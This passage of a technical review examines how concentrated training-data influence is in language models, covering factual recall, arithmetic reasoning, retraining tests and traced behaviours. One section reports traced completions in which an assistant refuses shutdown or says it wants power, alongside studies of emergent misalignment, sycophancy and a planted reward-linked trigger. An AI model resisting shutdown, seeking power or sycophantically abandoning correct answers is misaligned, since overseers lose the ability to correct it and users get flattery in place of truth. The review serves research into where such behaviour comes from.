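For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for the answer using keywords and a larger language model, then checked the matches by hand. They divided the scores by gradient length for this search, so the ranking differs from the one used to calculate the slopes.

The ranked documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. (The 7.4% represents two answers, but two out of 40 questions would be 5%.) For the question about the tallest mountain, documents with the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh.

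The contrast comes partly from the counting method. A factual answer needs one document, but a reasoning answer counts only if the top 500 documents contain every step, in one document or several. A two-step sum needs two results and a slope needs three. If each step were as easy to find as a fact, with a probability of 0.55, the search would find complete answers for 30% of the two-step sums and 17% of the slopes. That would be about nine of the smaller model's 40 questions, clearly more than the two actually found.

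For the larger model, where the corresponding probability is 0.30, the same reasoning predicts only two or three complete answers, and the chance of finding none is about 9%. The zero is therefore weak evidence of a difference. (These calculations assume that steps turn up independently, and they do not appear in the paper.)

An answer can also be missing from the top 500 because the sample doesn't contain it. The researchers checked this by searching a random part of the five million documents. In lower-ranked documents, they found results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but results for only three steps across all the slope and linear-equation questions. Only the sums are therefore a fair test of how much influence documents containing answers have.

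One of these completions provides the best single piece of evidence against retrieval. Two documents in the sample together contained its complete answer, but they ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st in influence out of five million. The lower-ranked document was among those that most reduced the completion's probability.

The top documents often contain a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

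### Facts traced through a whole corpus

The factual results also depend on sampling. If 100 documents in a corpus state a fact, a sample of one document in 200 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe the figures of 30% and 55% as low, but some of the missing answers may not have been in the sample.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by running TrackStar on all of C4. For 51.5% of their 5,415 facts, the top ten passages included one that entails the fact, meaning that the fact follows from the passage. BM25 found such a passage for 84.5%. For at least a third of the facts, then, C4 contained an entailing passage that TrackStar left out of its top ten. (A language model judged entailment, and about one in eight of its judgments was wrong.)

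The top passages differ between common and rare facts. Chang and colleagues estimated how common each fact is by counting the passages that mention both of its entities, such as a college and its country. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top-ten passages entail the fact, and another 40% at least partly match the name of one entity. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a California professor also named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed from the name.

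Both entailing and partly matching passages become less frequent for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages. Some of these facts come from faulty queries, such as one asking which country "City" is in. The researchers also suggest that the model learns common facts so early that their gradients have nearly vanished by the end of training, an effect called saturation. An influence score computed on the finished model would then miss documents that had a large effect when the model first trained on them.

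TrackStar's normalized scores suggest that a factual answer depends on more than the documents that state the fact. Some passages make the answer more likely in general, and others support it indirectly. For example, one top passage for a question about a man's native language stated only that he was born in Amsterdam. The scores can't show what share of the influence the top passages hold.

### Repetition, noise or missing documents

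Ruis and colleagues suggest that influence is less concentrated for facts because a model must see a fact many times to memorize it. Other evidence supports the premise. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when models with 360 million parameters were trained on invented facts, their accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also reports that a fact's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. If learning slows like this, each copy of a well-known fact has a small and similar effect, which would make influence less concentrated.

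However, repeated statements of the fact are too rare in the top 500 documents to explain the slopes, which are fitted to all 500. Across the 40 factual questions, the answer search found 30 occurrences for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, or fewer than one per 500 documents. The explanation could still work if documents that support a fact indirectly also have small and similar scores, but nobody has tested this.

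Noise in the larger model's scores is at least as plausible an explanation, since its rankings include irrelevant documents. The researchers noticed no such documents in the smaller model's rankings, and the difference between reasoning and factual recall is smaller and less consistent in that model.

The sample may also have missed rare documents that reasoning depends on. Influence would then be much more concentrated than the measured slopes suggest, and the models might be retrieving answers after all. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely and give several reasons of varying strength.

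They point out that the top documents are clearly relevant, and that answers were not influential even when they appeared in the sample. The second point is strong for the two-step sums but weak for slopes and linear equations, whose answers rarely appeared in the sample. The relevance of the top documents doesn't rule out more influential documents outside the sample.

They also cite the high statistical significance of the correlations. With five million documents, any correlation above about 0.001 is significant, so only the size of the correlations matters. The largest ones do support their case, because if two questions have nearly parallel gradients, any document, sampled or not, will affect both in a similar way. A document that strongly helps with just one of them is therefore unlikely. Their remaining argument is that the control questions mostly lack such correlations, but that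 isn't evidence about documents missing from the sample.

If each of the 60 different reasoning questions had ten highly influential documents of its own, a sample of one document in 200 would include three of these 600 documents on average, and the chance of missing them all would be 5%. With only two such documents per question, the chance would be 55%. Results such as 5 + 4 = 9 surely occur more than ten times in a large corpus, so the model is unlikely to be retrieving answers from documents specific to each question.

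The same calculation does much less to rule out influential documents that a whole task shares. If each of the three tasks depended on ten exceptional documents, a sample of this size would miss all 30 of them 86% of the time. (No cited paper makes either calculation.) If those documents were, for example, excellent explanations of how to calculate a slope, the models would be using procedures, as Ruis and colleagues believe, but influence would be highly concentrated. Their evidence for procedural knowledge is therefore stronger than their evidence that reasoning draws on many documents.

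### Later studies of mathematics and code

Training experiments suggest that models can learn a procedure from examples. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters was pretrained on solutions of at most ten steps each and then solved some problems that needed more. It can't have copied the longer solutions whole from its training data, although it may have reused parts of them.

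*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to trace mathematics and coding ability to fine-tuning data. Mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics ability, but many code examples also scored highly, and difficult mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and coding. Replacing easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding tasks with easy ones raised accuracy from 10% to 20% on a mathematics competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a coding benchmark.

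They measured influence on the average log-likelihood of 100 correct answers. This suits their goal of choosing training data, but it doesn't show how concentrated influence is for individual questions. A document that adds 1 nat to one answer and nothing to the other 99 gets the same score as one that adds 0.01 nats to each of the 100.

The role of code in pretraining is less clear. Ruis and colleagues found that the top 50 documents for reasoning questions included 50 to 62 times as many from StackExchange, a question site with a lot of programming content, as random selection would give. But StackExchange and other code were also overrepresented for the control questions, which require no reasoning, and among the documents with the most negative influence. Code may simply have a large effect, positive or negative, on any completion with a similar format.

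In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly which arithmetic the models had seen. Half the training text came from the web, and the other half was split equally between worked examples, single arithmetic facts, explanations in words, and code. The models saw problems that multiply and then add, but were tested on 200 that add and then multiply. A model with 152 million parameters solved all 200.

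The researchers removed one type of text at a time midway through training to see which types mattered. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Removing arithmetic facts lowered the number to 126, while removing code (139) or verbal explanations (144) made little difference. The model may have relied on worked examples partly because they were the only type laid out like the test.

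Influence scores for short stretches of the training run showed a similar pattern. Worked examples and arithmetic facts made up a quarter of the text but more than half of the most helpful 5% of blocks, which is 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share. They were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. The average score of each type was therefore close to zero, even though learning stopped without worked examples.

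The rankings of individual blocks hardly agreed between training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between rankings never exceeded 0.09, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped little more than they would by chance. But worked examples and arithmetic facts were overrepresented in every run they compared.

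## Behavioral outputs and broad traits

Researchers can use the correct answer to a factual or arithmetic question as the query. A trait such as sycophancy has no single wording, so they must first decide what to trace, and that choice alone can make influence look more or less concentrated.

### Four kinds of query

The simplest way to trace a behavior is to measure influence on one completion that shows it. Grosse and colleagues used this approach to trace an assistant's refusal to be shut down. The score covers every token in the completion, so documents that only support the phrasing count as influential, along with documents about machines that want to survive.

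Another choice is to average over many prompts. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a model that had learned to behave badly. A second model rated the answers, and the researchers weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore have weights of opposite sign, so the effects of features they share, such as being in English, mostly cancel.

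A contrast between two completions of the same prompt does this more directly. Because an influence score is linear in the query gradient, a document's influence on the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between its two scores. Suppose ten documents each add 0.05 nats to the behavior, while 100,000 others each add 0.0001 nats to almost any English answer. For a single completion, the ten have 0.5 of 10.5 nats, or 5%. If the contrast removes 90% of the general effect, they have 0.5 of 1.5 nats, or a third. But if the two scores have independent errors of equal size, the difference has an error 1.4 times as large, so more of the top of the ranking may be noise. (The example is invented.)

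Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares internal activations instead of probabilities. It measures how a model's responses differ before and after a stage of training, then looks for training examples with a similar difference in activations.

Finally, the query can be a direction in the model's activations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take a vector v that represents a trait such as "evil" at one layer, and replace the log-probability in the influence formula with

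f(x) = v · a(x),

where a(x) is the activation at that layer for input x. The score is then in units of activation instead of nats. Parameters in later layers can't affect a(x), so a document that changes the behavior only through those layers scores zero. This query can make influence more concentrated by ignoring everything about an answer except the trait, but it can also leave out documents that matter.

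### How averaging changes a top-k share

Averaging over prompts can only dilute influence if all the scores are zero or positive. Let s_q(i) be document i's score for prompt q, T_q the total for that prompt, and C_q the share of its top k documents. Now average the scores over the prompts, and let A be the k documents with the highest averages. Their share of the pooled influence is

C = Σ_q Σ_{i in A} s_q(i) / Σ_q T_q.

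For any one prompt, the documents in A can't have more influence than that prompt's own top k, so the inner sum is at most C_q T_q. Therefore

C ≤ Σ_q T_q C_q / Σ_q T_q.

The right-hand side is the average of the separate shares, weighted by each prompt's total influence. The two sides are equal only if the same k documents are the most influential for every prompt, allowing for ties.

For example, suppose that each of 100 prompts gets half its influence from ten documents and the rest from a very large number of others, and that total influence is the same for every prompt. If the ten documents are the same for every prompt, their pooled share is 50%. If five are the same and five differ, the pooled top ten have about 25%. If all ten differ, the pooled top ten have only about 0.5%, and it takes 1,000 documents to account for half the pooled influence. A trait can therefore have a low pooled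 share even when every instance of it depends on a few documents.

Real scores can be positive or negative, so the rule does not hold for them. Suppose document X scores +2 for each of two prompts. Eight other documents score +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, and another eight do the reverse. X has 20% of the positive influence for each prompt. When the scores are averaged over both prompts, the other sixteen documents score zero and X has 100%.

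The same thing can happen with random effects. In the earlier example where 1% of documents have an influence of 1 and the rest have none, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced the top 1%'s measured share to about 7%. If that noise is independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over 100 prompts cuts it to 0.1 and the share rises to about 20%. So a pooled figure can be higher or lower than the figures for single prompts, and a study needs to report both. (None of the cited papers derives these results.)

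### Role-play in pretrained models

Grosse and colleagues traced three completions in which an early assistant played a misaligned AI. In "shutdown" it refuses to consent to being switched off, in "paperclips" it plans to make paperclips until resources run out, and in "superintelligent" it says it wants power and resources.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences for "shutdown" were largely science fiction about lifelike machines, which often had some wish for self-preservation. In one, a spaceship's computer named Hal talks with a crew that is about to leave it. Another describes a man close to death in a desert and has no AI in it. The top sequences for the other two queries were almost entirely articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI.

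The 810-million-parameter model's top sequences mostly just shared words with the query. For "shutdown", they included a passage on Anglican bishops in the American colonies, which contains the word "existing". For "paperclips", one was the word "paper" repeated, with a score of 0.910. For the largest model, the paper shows the fourth-ranked sequence, which scored 0.075. A high score on a small model can therefore come from a single repeated word.

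The tails for "shutdown" and "paperclips_large" were among the heaviest in the study, judging by the fitted exponents. One possible but untested explanation is that few documents discuss machines that resist their operators, and the inverse curvature gives more weight to rare directions.

These are single completions, so they don't show whether the same documents are the most influential whenever a model expresses the trait. A translation test provides limited evidence. The researchers scored the ten most influential English sequences for the "shutdown" query against Korean and Turkish versions of it. The sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Averaging over languages would therefore probably dilute the influence of these ten sequences less in a large model than in a small one.

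Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model imitates themes in its training text, since they found no near-identical sentences. They consider this weak evidence against the alternative that the model plans toward its own goals. If planning ability came from many documents, none would rank at the top, and researchers wouldn't find the cause by reading the top sequences.

### Persona features in web text

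Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent villains and other characters, and fine-tuning amplifies these representations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web text that matches these representations.

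The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Artificially strengthening one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in a 27-billion-parameter model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each document activated each of 23 such features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the documents came from an open corpus of similar text.

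Activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 and the top 30,000 documents. Vetter and colleagues call this heavy-tailed, but it need not be. If activations followed an exponential distribution over all million documents, the drop would be about twofold. If a feature were active in only 50,000 of them, however, the same distribution would give a drop of nearly eightfold. (This calculation is not in their paper.)

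Features also differed in how many topics their top documents came from. For features related to villains and domination, these documents came mostly from a few topics. For some features related to sarcasm or rule-breaking, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top 1,000 documents. An even spread over the 24 topics would put about 4% in each.

Activation measures whether a document contains something like the trait, and the researchers call the link to pretraining correlational. When they reformatted the top documents as answers and fine-tuned models on them, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and at that rate about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. The content of the documents mattered, since on the 27-billion-parameter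 model, with identical settings, such pairs gave a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random documents. None of these experiments measured what share of the trait came from the top documents in pretraining.

### Unequal influence among bad advice

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can check their influence scores by training again, but the datasets are small and uniform. Paulo and colleagues used 5,900 examples of bad advice on one subject, such as careers, so the top 1% is 59 examples that closely resemble the rest. A trillion-token pretraining corpus has about two billion documents covering all kinds of subjects, so the concentration of influence in a fine-tuning dataset is weak evidence of how concentrated it is in pretraining.

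A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full set of bad career advice examples gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

The researchers also divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group alone. Compared with a random tenth, the top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the bottom group lowered it by about 20, with a fairly steady decline in between. If the random baseline is about 45% and the groups in between balance out, the top tenth accounts for about 14% of the sum of the ten rates (65 out of 450), compared with 10% if all groups were equal. This is a rough calculation that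 does not come from the paper, and rates from separate runs don't strictly add up. It suggests that the examples differ a lot in influence, but that a few do not dominate.

High-scoring examples tended to be more confident and more obviously wrong. One advised a paralegal moving into technology to get a certification in typewriting. A low-scoring one merely recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. These properties explained only part of the ranking, and filtering by them worked less well than filtering by influence.

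Different questions seemed to depend on mostly the same examples. Scores from 22 of the 44 questions predicted the outcome about as well as scores from all 44, and scores from one type of question carried over to other types. Averaging over prompts therefore probably loses little here, unlike in the example with 100 different sets of documents.

Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models agreed much less, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering one model's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with the model's own scores.

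### Tracing the trait or the text

Kowal and colleagues tested whether the choice of query changes which fine-tuning examples look influential. They took a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, and grouped the training examples by topic. Groups about legal terms, tax relief and food looked influential when they measured influence on the answer's probability, while groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime did when they measured influence on the "evil" direction.

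The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of four datasets, although both use gradients and the same curvature approximation. The paper also reports that the top group under the "evil" query scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under the ordinary query. That ratio is not evidence of how concentrated influence is, because one score is in units of activation and the other is in nats.

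Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. For the insecure-code dataset, training on all the examples gave an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, and training on the selected ones gave a score about ten times as high. But half of each dataset was harmless by design, so a method that only separated the two halves would also select a more harmful subset, even if all the harmful examples had equal influence. The experiment by Paulo and colleagues is a better test of whether influence is unequal because all their examples were bad.

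### Preference data

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. Two studies applied the same attribution method to this kind of data and got opposite results.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a model that had begun to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In the top-ranked preference pairs, the preferred response complied with such a request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the behavior by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

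Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a model that abandons correct answers when a user objects. Preference training raised the rate at which it did this from 12% to 32%, even though the data contained no clear example of the behavior. Removing the top 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs did not lower the rate.

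| Study | Training data | Examples removed | Effect on the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 5,900 examples of bad advice | Top 20% | 45% to about 40% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 5,900 examples of bad advice | Bottom 20% | 45% to almost 55% |
| Goodfire | 378,000 preference pairs | Top 8% | 63% reduction |
| Blank and colleagues | 260,000 preference pairs | Top 23% | No reduction |

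The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the responses. For half the pairs, a large model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the others, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

Blank and colleagues also found that it takes at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reach the full effect. They count this as evidence that the signal is diffuse, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If only 1,000 of the 125,000 pairs in that half carried the signal, a random 75,000 would include about 600 of them, and sycophancy would still rise gradually with sample size. Stronger evidence is that the 25,000 pairs another method rated most sycophantic had no greater effect than 25,000 random ones under the model's normal training settings. That method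 worked on a different preference dataset, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to be the only reason it failed here.

Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy in other models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which often added little.

### Reinforcement learning

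In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, and a reward determines which ones it learns from. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting with BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for planting a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten examples linking one invented word, "frobnitz", to another, "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned extra reward.

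Rollouts that earned the bonus did cause the behavior. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The table shows the fraction of each method's selected rollouts that had earned the bonus in three training runs.

| Method of selection | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
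|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that uses the behavior as a query | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random choice among early steps with a gradient | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Random choice from the whole run | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance, but so did ranking by gradient size without any query. Choosing at random from the early steps would have done better than either. The training method compares rollouts within small groups, and a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward produces no gradient. Influence can therefore look concentrated in a few steps because the model learned nothing from the others.

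Scoring each rollout separately did not solve the problem. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranks a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. Fluency, the probability the model assigned to each response, predicted this at least as well as the gradient methods. After a correction for fluency, gradient direction scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. On a fresh set of responses from the second model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance.

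In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone did have a positive cosine similarity (0.11 to 0.30) with a query built from places where the word occurs in real responses. In a whole response, the gradients of the other tokens obscure this similarity. Scoring short stretches of text might therefore work better. But the planted behavior was a single word, so it is unclear whether this would help with a trait such as sycophancy, which can run through an entire answer.

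## Whether retraining confirms the concentration

Influence scores are predictions about retraining, so researchers can test a claim about concentration by removing documents and retraining the model. If a few documents account for much of the influence, removing them should change the output far more than removing the same number of random ones, and the change should be about the sum of their scores. Suppose the positive scores for a query add up to 10 nats and the negative ones to −9, and the top 1% of documents account for 3 of the 10 nats. Removing that 1% should lower the log-probability by 3 nats, while removing a random 1% should lower it by only about 0.01 nats on average, because positive and negative scores mostly cancel.

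Beating random removal is easy, however. Even if scores followed an exponential distribution, the top 1% of positive documents would hold 5.6% of the positive influence, so any ranking with some real information should pass. A better test is to remove more and more documents and measure how the effect grows. If influence is concentrated, the first documents removed account for most of the effect.

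### When scores do not add up

Suppose a passage appears twice in the training data, and the log-probability of a completion is −1 with both copies, −2 with one and −10 with neither. Removing either copy alone lowers the log-probability by 1 nat, but removing both lowers it by 9 nats, far more than the 2 nats given by adding the individual effects. If documents are ranked by individual effect, an unduplicated document with an effect of 1.5 nats would rank above each copy, although removing the pair has six times the effect of removing that document.

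The sum can also be too high. If an answer depends on two facts from different documents, removing either document might raise the loss on it by 5 nats. Removing both would still raise it by only 5, although the two separate effects sum to 10.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that summed scores ignore all such interactions. To create a case with a known answer, they added a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels, which taught the model to misclassify any image with the pattern. For each test image, 50 training images were responsible. EK-FAC influence functions placed about three of them in the top 50, and TRAK did no better than chance. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations found 49.

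Redundancy is a likely reason, since the model can still learn the pattern from the other 49 images after one is removed. Another is that the trained model probably predicts the altered images almost perfectly, which leaves their gradients close to zero. Tailor and colleagues' own method scores a whole set of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without that set, and it found essentially all 50.

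Their removal tests gave more mixed results. On two image datasets, removing the sets chosen by their method usually changed more predictions than removing those chosen by influence functions or TRAK, though TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. For a language model fine-tuned on a small text dataset, EK-FAC did best when they removed few examples. Removing the k documents with the highest scores can therefore have less effect than removing a different set of k documents.

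### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which was developed from the datamodel regressions described earlier. They draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and train a model on each, ideally several times. For each subset, they predict the output on a query by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over queries. A value of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets correctly for every query.

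This test scores a method on how well it predicts the effect of random subsets, which depends on all the documents together. With random halves, a document with score w contributes w²/4 to the variance of the predicted output. Under the roughly exponential scores that Ruis and colleagues measured, the top 500 of five million documents account for about 1% of the sum of squares. A method that wrongly set all 500 scores to zero would still have a correlation of 0.995 with the true effects, and one that gave all 500 the wrong sign would have a correlation of 0.98. This calculation does not appear in any cited paper. If the tail were heavy enough for infinite variance, the documents with the largest scores would account for much more of the variance, and mistakes about them would be easier to detect.

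Training noise also lowers the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of the variance between runs on the same subset to the variance from the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model's fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained parameters, which probably explains much of the difference.

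If the ratio is λ and researchers average R runs per subset, a true correlation ρ appears as

ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

On CIFAR-10, the measured correlation would be only 48% of the true correlation with one run per subset and 77% with five. On WikiText-2, the figures are 85% and 96%. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

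These ratios compare noise with the effect of swapping half the data, which is far larger than the effect of one document. If all N documents had effects of size w, the variance between subsets would be Nw²/4, so the standard deviation between runs would be w√(λN/4). That is about 200 times the effect of one image for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, and about 21 times the effect of one passage for the 4,656 passages in WikiText-2, so removal tests have to remove groups of documents. This calculation is not in their paper.

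EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.464 on WikiText-2. After correction for noise, they explain about a quarter of the variance in expected outputs between training subsets.

### What near-normal outputs imply

Vary and colleagues also found that predictions and outputs were close to jointly normal. In 220 settings, the relation between two kinds of correlation was within 0.006 of what normal variables would give. This seems to be evidence against domination by a few documents, because if one document dominated, the outputs for random halves would form two clusters, one for the halves that contain the document and one for the halves that don't.

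But the argument is weak for more than a few documents. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is zero for a normal distribution. For m equally influential documents that are each in or out at random, it is −2/m, or −2 for one document, −0.2 for ten and −0.04 for 50. Near-normality therefore makes it unlikely that one or two documents dominate a typical query, but it is compatible with 50 passages, about 1% of WikiText-2, having all the influence. (Vary and colleagues draw no such conclusion in either direction.)

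The outputs were not exactly normally distributed, either. On WikiText-2, averaging more runs made the departures from normality larger, so noise doesn't explain them. A sum of independent effects from including or leaving out each document can't have positive excess kurtosis, so one possible cause is that documents interact.

### Predicting changes to one model

In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom remove training noise by fixing the starting parameters and the data order. They then ask how that specific model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data. Their method works backward through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to each training example's weight.

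With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods reached 0.25 on the first and did no better than guessing on the second. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

Adding up influence scores predicts the effect of small random removals very well. It may work less well for removing the top 1%, because the top 1% can include a whole group of duplicates, while a random 1% contains both copies of a duplicated passage only one time in 10,000.

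MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those from EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude. A scale error doesn't change top-k shares or tail exponents, but it matters for Grosse and colleagues' argument that such small scores are evidence of many sources. They used different models and a different target, so the size of the error may not carry over to their scores, but nobody has checked the scale of those scores by retraining.

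### Removing the top documents

Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC on fine-tuning data before using it on pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, ranked the 4,656 training examples by their influence on 50 validation examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again with five seeds. The table gives the resulting perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The last column is calculated from their results.

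| Examples removed | Random | Top by gradient dot product | Top by EK-FAC | EK-FAC's extra loss over random, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.09 | 22.16 | 22.49 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 22.12 | 22.22 | 22.66 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 22.20 | 22.35 | 22.88 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 | 0.040 |

Removing the first 50 examples, about 1% of the data, has 45% of the effect of removing 300. If all 300 had equal influence, the first 50 would account for 17% of the effect. If half the examples had positive scores and those scores followed an exponential distribution, the figure would be about 26%. This is some of the most direct evidence that influence is unequal among the top examples, and it comes from retraining rather than from the scores alone. But Ruis and colleagues don't compare the loss with the sum of the scores, and part of the leveling off could come from interactions between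 examples.

They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on two reading-comprehension datasets. On DROP, where the model writes its own answer, accuracy was 51% after removing the top 500 of 8,000 examples and 61% after removing 500 at random. With 2,000 examples removed, the figures were 38% and 57%, respectively. On RACE, which is multiple-choice, removing the top 1,000 of 10,000 examples gave 80%, compared with 85% for random removal. Each accuracy comes from only 50 questions, so the results are too noisy to show how quickly the effect levels off. The method's advantage over the gradient dot product was also smaller than on WikiText-2, and on DROP it disappeared when they removed 1,000 examples.

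Ruis and colleagues warn that removing a group of documents can have effects that single-document scores don't capture. They add that accuracy is a crude measure because it is unclear how many documents it takes to flip an answer.

In earlier work on images, Ilyas and colleagues came closer to testing the sum. They removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images and compared each set's summed datamodel weights with the actual change in a classifier's output. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The sets varied greatly in size and in how they were chosen, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but they did include the images with the largest weights.

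In the same study, for about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough to make the model misclassify the test image. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. This shows that many predictions are fragile, but it is weaker evidence about shares of influence, because an image that the model barely classifies correctly can become misclassified even if the removed images held a small part of the total influence.

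### Pretraining with and without a property

Fine-tuning tests such as these and the earlier removal of bad-advice examples don't show what happens in language model pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that had a target property. They then took queries that only the model trained on all the text got right and counted how many of the top ten sentences had the property.

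With 5.6 billion tokens of general text, precision in the top ten reached 86% for "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". Precision for facts was at most 35%. A plain word search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time.

Many of the other top sentences were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn where "himself" belongs. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned just one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both.

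High precision didn't mean that the model needed the sentences. For words such as "anymore" that normally require a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to chance (50%). For "there" with a quantifier, the construction with the best precision, accuracy stayed above chance after the relevant sentences were removed. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect their filter missed some examples.

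Retraining without the sentences about facts the full model got right lowered accuracy on well-supported Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. That understates the effect, because the retrained model also got some new facts right. For instance, with the sentences about Warsaw removed, it was less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country. Of the roughly 660 facts that the full model got right, the retrained model got 261 (about 40%) wrong. It still got the rest right, either because the filter missed some mentions or because the model could infer the answer from other text.

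These experiments test whether the top documents are relevant, but they don't measure how much of the influence those documents hold. The scores are unit-normalized, so they can't give shares in nats. Each model also comes from a single seed.

### Removing indirect evidence

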